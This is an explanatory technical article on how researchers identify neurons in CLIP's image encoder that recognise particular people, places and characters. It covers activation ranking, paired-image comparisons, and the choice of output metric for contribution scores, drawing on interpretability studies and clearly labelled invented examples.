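# Finding the neurons that CLIP's image encoder uses to recognise particular people, places and other named entities

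## What is a "knowledge neuron" in CLIP's image encoder?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in January 2021, is a model that matches pictures with text. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called the image embedding, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on pictures from the web and their captions, so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors. Web captions are full of proper names, and CLIP learned to match many of these as well as general words like "dog". Given a photograph and a list of candidates, it can often pick the right politician, landmark, cartoon character or brand. Particular named things like these are called entities, as opposed to categories.

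A knowledge neuron in CLIP's image encoder is a single unit that a scoring method ranks among the most important for recognising one entity. The term comes from work on language models. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the full procedure to named entities in CLIP's image encoder, so the evidence has to come from studies of CLIP neurons for other concepts, of other vision transformers, and of language models.

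### How CLIP puts a name to a picture

CLIP has no built-in list of people or places. The user supplies the candidates, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how the model chooses among them. The user puts each name into a template such as "A photo of ...", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector $t_j$. The image encoder does the same for the picture $I$. CLIP then takes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so that only direction counts), multiplies it by a scale $s$, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into probabilities that add up to one:

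$$p(\text{name } j \mid I) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(I,t_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\,s\cos(I,t_k)}}$$

CLIP learned the scale during training, and OpenAI capped it at 100. Researchers call the whole procedure zero-shot classification because it needs no further training on the candidates.

The scale turns small differences between cosines into large differences in probability. In an invented example, three names have cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 with a photograph. Without the scale, the softmax would give them roughly 35%, 33% and 32%. With a scale of 100, the first name gets 99.3%. A shift of only 0.01 in the gap between two cosines changes the odds between their names by a factor of about 2.7, so a small change to the image embedding, of a size that a few neurons might supply, can change which name ranks first.

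*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP identifies celebrities in photographs with 59.2% accuracy when choosing from 100 names and 43.3% when choosing from 1,000. Guessing would give 1% and 0.1%. CLIP therefore recognises many celebrities, but it also picks the wrong name for many faces, and the result depends on which other names are on the list. It also depends on the text encoder, whose contribution is not measured by scores for neurons in the image encoder. For example, the image encoder could place every photograph of a minor actor close together, and CLIP would still fail to name him if the text encoder put his name somewhere else.

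### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI built CLIP's image encoder in two designs, vision transformers and ResNets. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts the picture into square patches. In ViT-B/16 ("B" for the Base size, 16 for the edge of a patch in pixels), a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position to give a patch token. The model then places one more vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The class token starts out the same for every picture.

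The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical-looking blocks, 12 of them in ViT-B/16, each with its own weights. Every block has an attention layer (MSA in the formula) followed by an MLP layer:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the next step. Attention moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted mixture of all the others. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The MLP layer works on each token separately. Both layers add their output to the token's vector, as the plus signs show, rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

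After the last block, CLIP discards the patch tokens and multiplies the class token by a projection matrix to produce the image embedding. Information in a patch token, such as the outline of a tower or half a face, can therefore affect the choice of name only if a later attention layer carries it into the class token. No attention layer follows the MLP in the last block, so the activations of that MLP's neurons on the 196 patch tokens have no effect on the output.

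The ResNet versions are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. They have no tokens of this kind and no transformer-style MLP layers. OpenAI's main change to the usual ResNet was at the end of the network, where a single attention layer pools the positions of the picture into one vector instead of averaging them. A "neuron" in a ResNet is normally a channel, meaning the output of one filter across all positions. The best-known findings about CLIP and named entities concern channels in CLIP's ResNets and come from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021). Applying those findings to the hidden units of a transformer needs separate justification.

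### Which units count as neurons

An MLP layer consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. The first map widens the token's vector to four times its length, and the second returns it to its original length. The nonlinear function is a fast approximation to GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Both the factor of four and the function appear in a copy of CLIP's code in the documentation of Backprop, a software library. A neuron is one unit of the widened vector, and its activation is its value after the nonlinear function. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) use the word in this sense in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

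ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, and the larger ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 4,096. The table also includes ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, and Gandelsman and colleagues ran most of their experiments on it. The token counts are for images of 224 by 224 pixels and include the class token.

| Model | Blocks | Tokens per picture | Neurons per block | Neurons in total | MLP output dimensions in total |
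|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 50 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 9,216 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 197 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 9,216 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 257 | 4,096 | 98,304 | 24,576 |

Each neuron has a separate activation on every token, so one picture produces about 7.3 million activations in ViT-B/16. "The activation of neuron 500 on this photograph" is therefore ambiguous until a researcher picks a token or a way of combining the activations across tokens.

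The last column is there because some papers use the word "neuron" differently. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for neurons in ViT-L/14 that prefer certain shapes and colours. They count 24,576 neurons (24 blocks times 1,024), which are the output dimensions of the MLP layers. (They also describe both layers of the MLP as 1,024 wide, but the hidden one has 4,096 units.) Each output dimension is a sum to which all 4,096 hidden units in the block contribute, so "neuron 563 in block 16" in their paper is not hidden unit 563 of that block, and a finding about one is no evidence about the other.

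### Where the term comes from

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) coined the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ...", and used a method that adds up gradients to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer. They called the few neurons that scored high across many wordings of the same fact its knowledge neurons. Their version of BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, the same as ViT-B/16, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues took ViT's Base and Large sizes directly from BERT.

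Why look in the MLP layers? Dai and colleagues took the idea from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The starting point is a way of writing the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i + b_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $b_i$ and $b$ are constants. Each neuron $i$ has two vectors, a key $k_i$ from the first linear map and a value $v_i$ from the second. The dot product of $k_i$ and $x$ determines how active the neuron is, and the neuron adds $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. On this view, a neuron resembles an entry in a lookup table, since the layer adds the value if the input matches the key.

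The algebra holds for any MLP layer of this form, whatever the model has learned, but whether the entries mean anything is an empirical question. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer language model. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly shared words in the lower layers and more often shared topics, such as television shows, in the upper layers. The study also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least about 68% of cases, the word ranked highest by the layer as a whole was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own neuron.

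*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) extends the key-value view to vision transformers that sort images into a fixed set of classes, where one can compare a neuron's value vector with the vector of each class. In CLIP, the candidate names would have to serve as the classes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues hypothesise that CLIP's MLP layers may store visual concepts in the way those of language models are thought to store facts. Even for language models, the key-value view is less settled than the term "key-value memory" suggests, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the MLP layer.

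Adapting the method from BERT to CLIP also leaves some questions open. BERT predicts the missing word at a known position, and Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons there. The nearest equivalent in CLIP is the class token, but much of the relevant computation may happen at the patches. BERT's answer comes from a fixed vocabulary, whereas CLIP's comes from a list of names the researcher writes, so it is unclear what number a neuron's score should explain. The equivalent of several wordings of one fact is several photographs of one person, which differ in many more ways than the wordings do.

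### Recognising someone and knowing facts about them

The two cases also involve different kinds of knowledge. Dai and colleagues studied relations between entities, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. An image encoder has to solve an earlier problem, identifying an entity from its appearance. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) distinguish image-entity binding (who is in this picture?) from entity-entity relations (where was he born?) in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*.

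Experiments by Wu and colleagues show that editing a model can change the name it gives for a picture without changing which entity the picture leads it to. They worked with large vision-language models, which feed the output of an image encoder into a language model, and used existing editing methods to make the models give a new name for a picture, such as "Donald Trump" for a photograph of Joe Biden. One method, MEND, succeeded on 99.0% of the edited questions in the model LLaVA. But when asked for facts about the person in the same pictures, such as the university he attended, the edited model gave the original person's facts 92.1% of the time, compared with 92.2% before the edit. When asked in plain text for Biden's full name, with no picture, the edited models often replied with Trump's.

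Methods that edited the visual side of the model did not add to this last confusion. This is weak evidence, because a question without a picture never passes through the visual side, so editing that side could hardly change the answer. The LLaVA result is more informative. There, the visual edit cut the rate of old facts to 51.2%, which suggests that part of the link between face and identity lies on the visual side.

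CLIP's image encoder could have only the first kind of knowledge, because it outputs a vector and cannot answer a question about a birthplace. A user can have CLIP rank captions like "a person born in Dublin" against a picture, but the ranking mixes what the picture shows with what the text encoder associates with the words, so it is poor evidence about the image encoder.

### Responding, contributing and storing

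"The neuron for Spider-Man" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that the neuron responds to Spider-Man, meaning that its activation is high on pictures of him and mostly low on other pictures. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* gives this example and compares it with a famous neuron in the human brain that fired for photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page, the Spider-Man neuron is in the final layer of one of CLIP's ResNets, so it is a channel and is not part of an MLP layer.

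A neuron contributes to recognition if its activity makes the right name more likely, but a neuron can respond to a person without doing this. For example, a neuron might fire on every photograph of a certain singer because she always appears under stage lights. If its value vector pushes the image embedding towards all singers' names equally, it does not help distinguish her from the other singers on the list. A neuron can also, at least in principle, contribute without responding selectively. One that fires on any face may be indispensable for naming her, and just as indispensable for naming everybody else. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) tests response and contribution separately in a language model that takes pictures as input. It first identifies neurons that are active for particular image content, and then shows that changing their activity can remove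 the concept from the model's caption.

In CLIP, a single neuron's contribution is hard to see. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that many neurons encode the same concept, so when a researcher switches one off, the others compensate. Removing a neuron can therefore change almost nothing, even if that neuron helps CLIP recognise an entity.

Storage is the strongest claim, and it concerns the model's weights, while the other two concern what happens when the model processes a picture. For a neuron to store the link between a face and a name, its key would have to pick out that face and its value would have to push the embedding towards that name. Changing those weights should then break this link and leave others intact. Dai and colleagues "hypothesize" that the MLP layers store knowledge, but their method measures contribution, so a high score makes a neuron a "knowledge neuron" only in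 the sense that it contributes. Storage is even harder to infer from contribution if a neuron has several roles, as neurons in CLIP often do. Gandelsman and colleagues found single neurons whose effect on the embedding corresponds to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

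## Can a neuron's activation alone show that it recognises an entity?

A high activation can show that a neuron responds to an entity, but not that the neuron contributes to the name CLIP chooses. Researchers still start with activations, mostly because they are easy to compute. One pass of the pictures through the image encoder gives a value for every neuron, without gradients or changes to the model. The idea that CLIP has neurons for particular people also rests on activation evidence, from a study that Goh and his colleagues published in March 2021.

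### Person neurons in CLIP's ResNets

Goh's team examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on the mid-sized RN50-x4. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset pictures that activated it most, the English words that activated it most when shown as images, and synthetic pictures optimised to increase its activation. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and another 18% polysemantic.

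Some of the interpretable neurons respond to one person or character, but even the standard example, the Spider-Man neuron (number 244 in RN50-x4), responds to much more than the character. It is active for photographs of the costume and comic-book drawings, but also for the villains of the stories, real spiders and the printed word "spider".

The team studied the Donald Trump neuron most closely. Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model, and *clip enrichment circuits*, a separate study of the smaller model RN50, also reports a "Trump" feature in the final layer. To measure how selective the neuron is, the team split its range of activations into equal steps and sampled about 650 pictures across them. A labeller then sorted the pictures into categories without seeing the activations. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Goh, plotted the results and made other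 plots like this one, labelling more than 1,500 pictures for them.

Over 90% of the pictures that drove the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero had to do with Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. gave negative values. The team read these values before the ResNet's nonlinear function, the ReLU. Later layers never receive the negative values because the ReLU sets them to zero.

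The 90% figure is the share of strongly activating pictures that relate to Trump. Goh warns that such plots show precision but not recall, which here is the share of Trump pictures that activate the neuron strongly. For example, if a collection held 1,000 pictures of Trump among a million others, and the neuron passed the threshold on 100 pictures, 95 of which showed him, its precision would be 95%. But it would have stayed below the threshold on 905 of the 1,000 pictures of him.

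The team therefore also chose images by person. They searched Google Images for various public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed by hand the photographs without a clear view of the face, and took the neuron's median activation for each figure. Using the same search phrase for everyone is a sensible control, because a neuron that responded only to podiums would score about the same for all of them. Instead, the response roughly followed how closely people associate each figure with Trump. Goh describes a landscape of associations with Trump himself as the tallest peak.

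This makes a moderate activation hard to interpret, since it could come from an unclear picture of Trump or a clear one of Pence. This ambiguity also matters for most people CLIP can name, because the vast majority have no neuron of their own. According to Goh, CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often for related concepts, and the Trump neuron helps represent Pence.

Researchers at OpenAI ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often tell which were taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. But they could not find a San Francisco neuron, or break the city down into neurons for simpler concepts like "California" and "city". They suspect that the information lies in a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons) or in some more complicated structure. A search that scores neurons one at a time can therefore miss an entity that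 CLIP recognises well.

### Why a printed name can excite the same neuron as a face

CLIP's training is a likely explanation. A photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume and a picture of the words "Spider-Man" on a poster tend to have captions containing the same name. Training moves both image embeddings towards their captions' embeddings, and a neuron near the output that is active for either picture helps with both. Goh makes a similar but more general argument that a text encoder naturally learns abstract topics, so the image encoder has to learn visual counterparts to match it.

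Printed words can also override what the rest of the picture shows. In one of Goh's examples, CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" written over the photograph eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. Goh calls this a typographic attack.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how printed text gets into the class token of CLIP's vision transformers. The researchers wrote wrong labels on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories and trained linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, some to predict the object and others to predict the printed label. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the printed label stayed low and then climbed steeply in the second half of the network, ending above 99% in all the models tested. The label information came from a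 small set of attention heads that attend to the patches containing text. When the researchers switched off these heads' contribution to the class token, CLIP's accuracy on the mislabelled pictures rose by up to 22 percentage points, while its accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than one point.

Hufe and colleagues worked with categories and attention heads, so their results don't identify any neuron for a named entity. But they suggest that information from a face and from a written name can reach the class token by partly different routes, and that MLP neurons in the first half of the network are unlikely to respond to both on that token.

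A unit may also respond to any lettering, whatever it spells. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes some units whose most activating pictures share only the presence of text, and others whose pictures clearly share an object, such as a mallard. Names with similar spelling can also activate the same neuron. Goh found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The pictures used to test an entity neuron therefore need to include photographs with no readable text and pictures with other names printed on them, preferably some with similar spelling.

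### Ranking neurons by activation

For a vision transformer, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect varied pictures of the entity, along with pictures of other entities and of ordinary things.
2. Run them all through the image encoder and reduce each neuron's activations on a picture to one number, for example its value on the class token, or its mean or maximum over the patches.
3. For each neuron, rank the pictures by that number.
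4. Compute from the ranking how strongly the neuron prefers one entity, and sort the neurons by the result.

The choice between mean and maximum activation in step 2 can change which neuron ranks higher. Suppose a face covers 10 of the 196 patches in ViT-B/16, and one neuron has an activation of 5 on those patches and zero elsewhere. Its mean activation is about 0.26. A second neuron, with an activation of 0.5 on every patch, has a higher mean of 0.5. But the first neuron's maximum is ten times the second's.

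Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues give a fully specified version of steps 3 and 4. They generated 500 pictures, each with one to five simple objects, and recorded 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. For every unit they took the 30 pictures with the highest activation and counted how often each feature $i$ occurred in them, which gives $o_i$. They turned the counts into shares and computed the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

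$$a_i = \frac{o_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} o_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} a_i \log a_i$$

Low entropy means a few features dominate the top pictures. The researchers sorted all 24,576 units by their entropy $H$ and treated those with the lowest values as "feature neurons". These units are MLP output dimensions, but the algorithm would work just as well on hidden units.

The following invented examples assume that each of the top 30 pictures contains a single object, and they use natural logarithms. If a unit has no preference, the shares are almost even and $H$ is about 2.77. If every top picture shows a circle, with colours and positions evenly mixed, $H$ is about 2.23. It can't get near zero because each circle also has a colour and a position, which make up two thirds of the counts. If the top pictures are half circles and half squares, $H$ is about 2.46. For pink circles in all positions,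 $H$ drops to about 1.64, so the measure ranks a unit that responds to a specific combination above one that responds to a shape in general.

The method can be applied to entities by replacing the 16 features with a list of names. Suppose a collection has photographs of 100 people, with one person in each. If 27 of a neuron's top 30 pictures show the same person and the other three show three different people, $H$ is about 0.43. If all 30 show different people, it is 3.40. But if there are only ten photographs of each person, then even for a perfect neuron, 20 of the top 30 pictures must show other people. If those were all different people, $H$ would be about 2.63. The number of top pictures should therefore not exceed the number of photographs per person.

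The ranking also depends on what the collection contains. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues point out that a unit with high entropy may respond most strongly to something that none of their shapes display. When the target is a person, the more worrying error is the opposite one, where the wrong neuron scores well. If all the photographs of one politician show him in front of a flag and nobody else's do, a flag neuron will get an excellent score as his neuron. The researchers started with ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset but switched to simple shapes because activations on photographs were harder to analyse, a difficulty that also applies to photographs of celebrities.

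### Automatic labels

Another approach starts from the neuron and looks for a description that fits it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) automates this by using CLIP to score how well each word in a list of candidates matches each picture in a set. It then records the activation of a neuron in the network being studied on the same pictures, and picks the word whose scores across the pictures are most similar to the neuron's activations. The results depend heavily on how similarity is measured. Plain cosine similarity worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron, so the researchers used a function that concentrates on the pictures that activate it strongly.

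The labelled networks were ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP itself. The descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The list of candidates made a large difference. For neurons in the last layer of one classifier, where the right answer is known, the average similarity between the label and the true class name was 0.79 when the candidates were 20,000 common English words and 0.99 when they were the class names themselves. A list of common words contains few people's names, so a neuron for a particular actor would probably be labelled "actor" or "movie". Adding names would help, but CLIP would then have to match them to faces, which it often gets wrong.

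*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels for a neuron. The search starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score highest for the neuron and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model receives the labels tried so far with their scores and suggests a new one. An image generator then makes five pictures of the new label, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a more general label that summarises the best ones, and the method keeps the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the search began with "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

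LINE has not been tested on CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues used ResNets, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, and DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without captions. Entities would be difficult for LINE because the image generator has to be able to draw the person, and the search has to get from ImageNet classes to a name. LINE missed a feature for graduation attire, which the researchers attribute partly to unrelated starting labels.

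It is also unclear how well such labels describe even a neuron's response. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 ways of evaluating them into one framework and tests the metrics with two sanity checks. Many common metrics fail, including any that look only at strongly activating inputs. For example, if a neuron's top pictures all show Spider-Man, the labels "Spider-Man", "superhero" and "person in a costume" fit them equally well, and choosing between them requires pictures further down the ranking. The benchmark on which LINE did best uses two metrics that fail, the area under the curve and the mean activation difference. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this and add a comparison across a whole dataset, where LINE also came first overall.

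They also report what they call a causal analysis. They used an image editor to remove the labelled object, such as a volcano, from a photograph, and the neuron's activation dropped almost to zero. The experiment shows that the volcano caused the activation, but not that the activation affected the classifier's answer.

### Comparing pairs of pictures

Researchers can also find neurons by removing an object from a picture. They take a photograph, make a copy that differs in one respect, and look for the neurons whose activation changes most. Because the background stays the same, a neuron that responds only to the flag behind the politician won't stand out. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) uses a simple form of this method on CLIP's convolutional layers. It takes the 100 image patches that activate a neuron most, turns them grey, and measures the difference in activation to see how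 much the neuron depends on colour.

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, looked for neurons tied to whole objects in MiniGPT-4, which writes captions by passing the output of an image encoder to the language model Llama-2 7B. They searched the feed-forward (MLP) layers of Llama-2, at the positions where it receives the picture, but did not search the image encoder. Their targets were everyday categories such as "bear", "banana" and "bed", with 90 pictures in total.

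In the first stage, the researchers painted out the object by filling its area in from the surroundings, ran the original and edited pictures through the model, and subtracted the activations. A neuron became a candidate if the difference exceeded a threshold on at least one part of the picture. In the second stage, they multiplied each candidate's activation by the gradient of the model's score for the right word, which is how fast that score changes with the activation, and discarded neurons whose product fell below another threshold. They set both thresholds by hand for each picture.

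They then added random noise to the remaining neurons. On average, the object was missing from the caption 77% of the time, and captions for pictures of other objects still named those objects 70% of the time. One caption described a brown bear on a rocky outcrop as "a large, dark-haired man". These results support using the two stages together, but they don't show how well activation differences would have worked without the gradient filter, which Sato and Takagi added to remove neurons that were active for unrelated reasons.

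Painting out a named entity removes too much to isolate the neurons that recognise it. If the entity is a person, the face, body and clothes disappear along with the identity, so every neuron that responds to faces in general will show a large difference in activation. The table gives invented activations for two neurons on a photograph of a singer.

| Invented neuron | Original photograph | Singer painted out | Another singer in her place |
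|---|---|---|---|
| A, active for any face | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| B, active for this singer | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Painting her out gives a difference of 3.5 for neuron A and 2.8 for neuron B, so A ranks first. Replacing her with another singer gives differences of 0.1 and 2.6, so B ranks first. Swapping only her face would be a stricter test still, because it keeps the hair, clothes and pose. All these tests depend on the quality of the edit. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that their image editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, and a neuron that responds to an artefact will also show a difference.

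### Active neurons that don't affect the name

Even a perfect pair shows only how the picture affects the neuron. Of the methods above, only Sato and Takagi's gradient stage measures how the neuron then affects the model's output. Goh's team did test some neurons for such an effect by giving CLIP a blank image, artificially raising one neuron's activation in the last layer, and confirming that the score for the corresponding word went up. But they did this for emotion words, and the detailed case for the Trump neuron is based on activations.

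Gandelsman and colleagues found that, in CLIP's vision transformers, each neuron's effect through later attention heads is significant for fewer than 2% of images. A researcher cannot tell from a high activation alone whether a given photograph is one of them.

How often would the most active neuron turn out not to matter? The closest available test comes from language models. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons specific to each of 200 well-known entities, using prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They standardised each neuron's activation against 399 general prompts to get a value $z$, and scored the neuron by how strong and how steady $z$ was over all the prompts about one entity:

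$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The same formula would work for photographs of one person, but if the comparison set were general pictures, a neuron that is active for every face would also score well.

Yona and colleagues then took the top neuron for each entity and multiplied its activation by a negative number. For Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B, this cut a normalised measure of recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the change substantially reduced recall for that entity specifically, without disrupting the model. It did not do so for the other 69, even though each neuron was the strongest and steadiest for its entity and Qwen2.5-7B gave the clearest results of the seven models studied.

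## Which output should the score explain?

To compute a neuron's contribution score, a researcher must first choose which output the score should explain. CLIP has several candidate outputs, and the same neurons can rank very differently depending on the choice.

### Four possible outputs

Suppose a picture $I$ shows Angela Merkel, and $t_M$ is the text encoder's vector for her name. At least four numbers could stand for "CLIP recognises Merkel":

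- the cosine similarity between the picture and her name, $c_M = \cos(I, t_M)$
- the scaled logit, $z_M = s\,c_M$, which is the number that goes into the softmax
- the probability $p_M$ that the softmax gives her name among all the candidates
- the margin over a close rival $R$, which is $z_M - z_R$

The cosine and the scaled logit rank neurons in the same order because the scale $s$ is constant after training. The probability and the margin can rank them differently because they also depend on other names.

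In an invented example, the scale is 100, and a photograph of Merkel has a cosine of 0.28 with her name, 0.25 with Ursula von der Leyen's and 0.22 with Christine Lagarde's. Ablating neuron A (for example, setting its activation to zero) lowers only the cosine with Merkel's name, by 0.015. Ablating neuron B lowers all three cosines by 0.015. Ablating neuron C raises only the cosine with von der Leyen's name, by 0.015.

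| Output | All neurons active | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with Merkel's name | 0.28 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.28 |
| Scaled logit | 28 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 28 |
| Probability of Merkel | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Margin over von der Leyen | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A cosine score ranks A and B equally and gives C zero. But B has no influence on which name CLIP chooses. It might be a neuron for faces, which moves the embedding towards people's names in general. C does influence the choice, because it lowers the strongest rival's score. Real neurons rarely leave the margin exactly unchanged, as B does. For example, a neuron that adds a component unrelated to any name makes the embedding longer, which shrinks every cosine by the same percentage and so narrows the margin slightly.

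*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the margin between two classes, although it scores automatically extracted concepts instead of neurons. The sign of a concept's score shows which class the concept favours, and the size shows how much the concept affects the choice between them.

The probability also gives B a score of zero, but it has a different problem: it barely changes when CLIP is already confident. Its slope with respect to the cosine is

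$$\frac{\partial p_M}{\partial c_M} = s\,p_M(1-p_M)$$

At a scale of 100, the slope is 25 when Merkel's probability is 0.5, but only 0.01 when it is 0.9999. Suppose a clearer photograph has a cosine of 0.33 with her name and the same cosines as before with the other two. Ablating A still lowers the margin by 1.5, but the probability only falls from 0.9996 to 0.9984. If a researcher averages probability scores over many photographs, the ones CLIP classifies less confidently will largely determine which neurons rank highest.

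Experiments on language models show that the choice of output can change where a piece of knowledge appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the answer changes. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers at the last token of a fact's subject looked more important when the researchers measured probability than when they measured the logit difference, the margin between two answers. The researchers also argue that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. This could happen in the Merkel example, because removing a neuron that works against her name can hardly raise her probability if it is already 0.9996.

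*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends comparing several measures and relying most on the logit difference where they disagree. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, describes probabilities as useful too, because they distinguish a change specific to one answer from a shift across the whole vocabulary. A margin also makes this distinction, but only for one pair of answers.

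The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) supports explaining the softmax output instead of the logit, because this shows why the model preferred one class to the others. The researchers also got good results with vision transformers. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the difference between explaining logits and probabilities shrinks as the number of classes grows. Both studies looked for important parts of the picture, not important neurons. The choice probably still matters in CLIP even with a long list of names, because two or three similar people can take nearly all the probability that the right name doesn't get.

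For named entities, the margin is probably the best default. Its main weakness is that it depends on one rival. For example, a neuron for German flags could score well as a Merkel neuron if the rival is Lagarde, who is French. Averaging the margin over several rivals reduces this problem. Another option is the log odds, $\log\frac{p_M}{1-p_M}$, which compare Merkel with the whole list and don't flatten out near a probability of 1. In the example, ablating A lowers them from 2.95 to 1.45, and ablating B leaves them unchanged.

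### How the list of names changes the result

The choice of rivals determines whether a high score identifies neurons for people, for politicians or for Merkel. The table shows the margin scores of three more invented neurons. Each one raises the cosine for certain names by 0.02, again at a scale of 100.

| Names the neuron favours | Rival: Eiffel Tower | Rival: Adele | Rival: von der Leyen |
|---|---|---|---|
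| Every person | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Every politician | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merkel only | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the rival is the Eiffel Tower, a neuron for people in general looks just as good as one for Merkel. Using Adele, a singer, as the rival rules out the general neuron but not the one for politicians. Von der Leyen is the most useful rival because she, like Merkel, is a German politician and a woman of about the same age.

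OpenAI's own tests show that adding one close alternative to the list of captions or labels can substantially change CLIP's answers, even though the image encoder and the pictures stay the same. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP chose the right caption for surveillance pictures 91.8% of the time. When the researchers added a caption that was nearly right, such as one with a red car instead of a white one, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP picked the added caption 40.7% of the time. In another test, CLIP gave 35.0% of pictures of children aged three to nine labels related to crime or animals. Adding the label "child" to the list cut this to 4.3%. Neither test used named entities.

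Once the list of names is long, making it longer has little effect. Going from 1,000 names to 2,000 lowers CLIP's accuracy on celebrities by only about one percentage point. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022), which introduced a model for video and sound and used CLIP for comparison, reports that ViT-B/32 picked the right celebrity from 120 names 86% of the time. OpenAI reported only 59.2%, even though it tested the much larger ViT-L/14 with a shorter list, so the gap presumably comes from differences in the people and pictures. CLIP's accuracy on one collection of celebrities is therefore weak evidence of how well it will recognise those in another.

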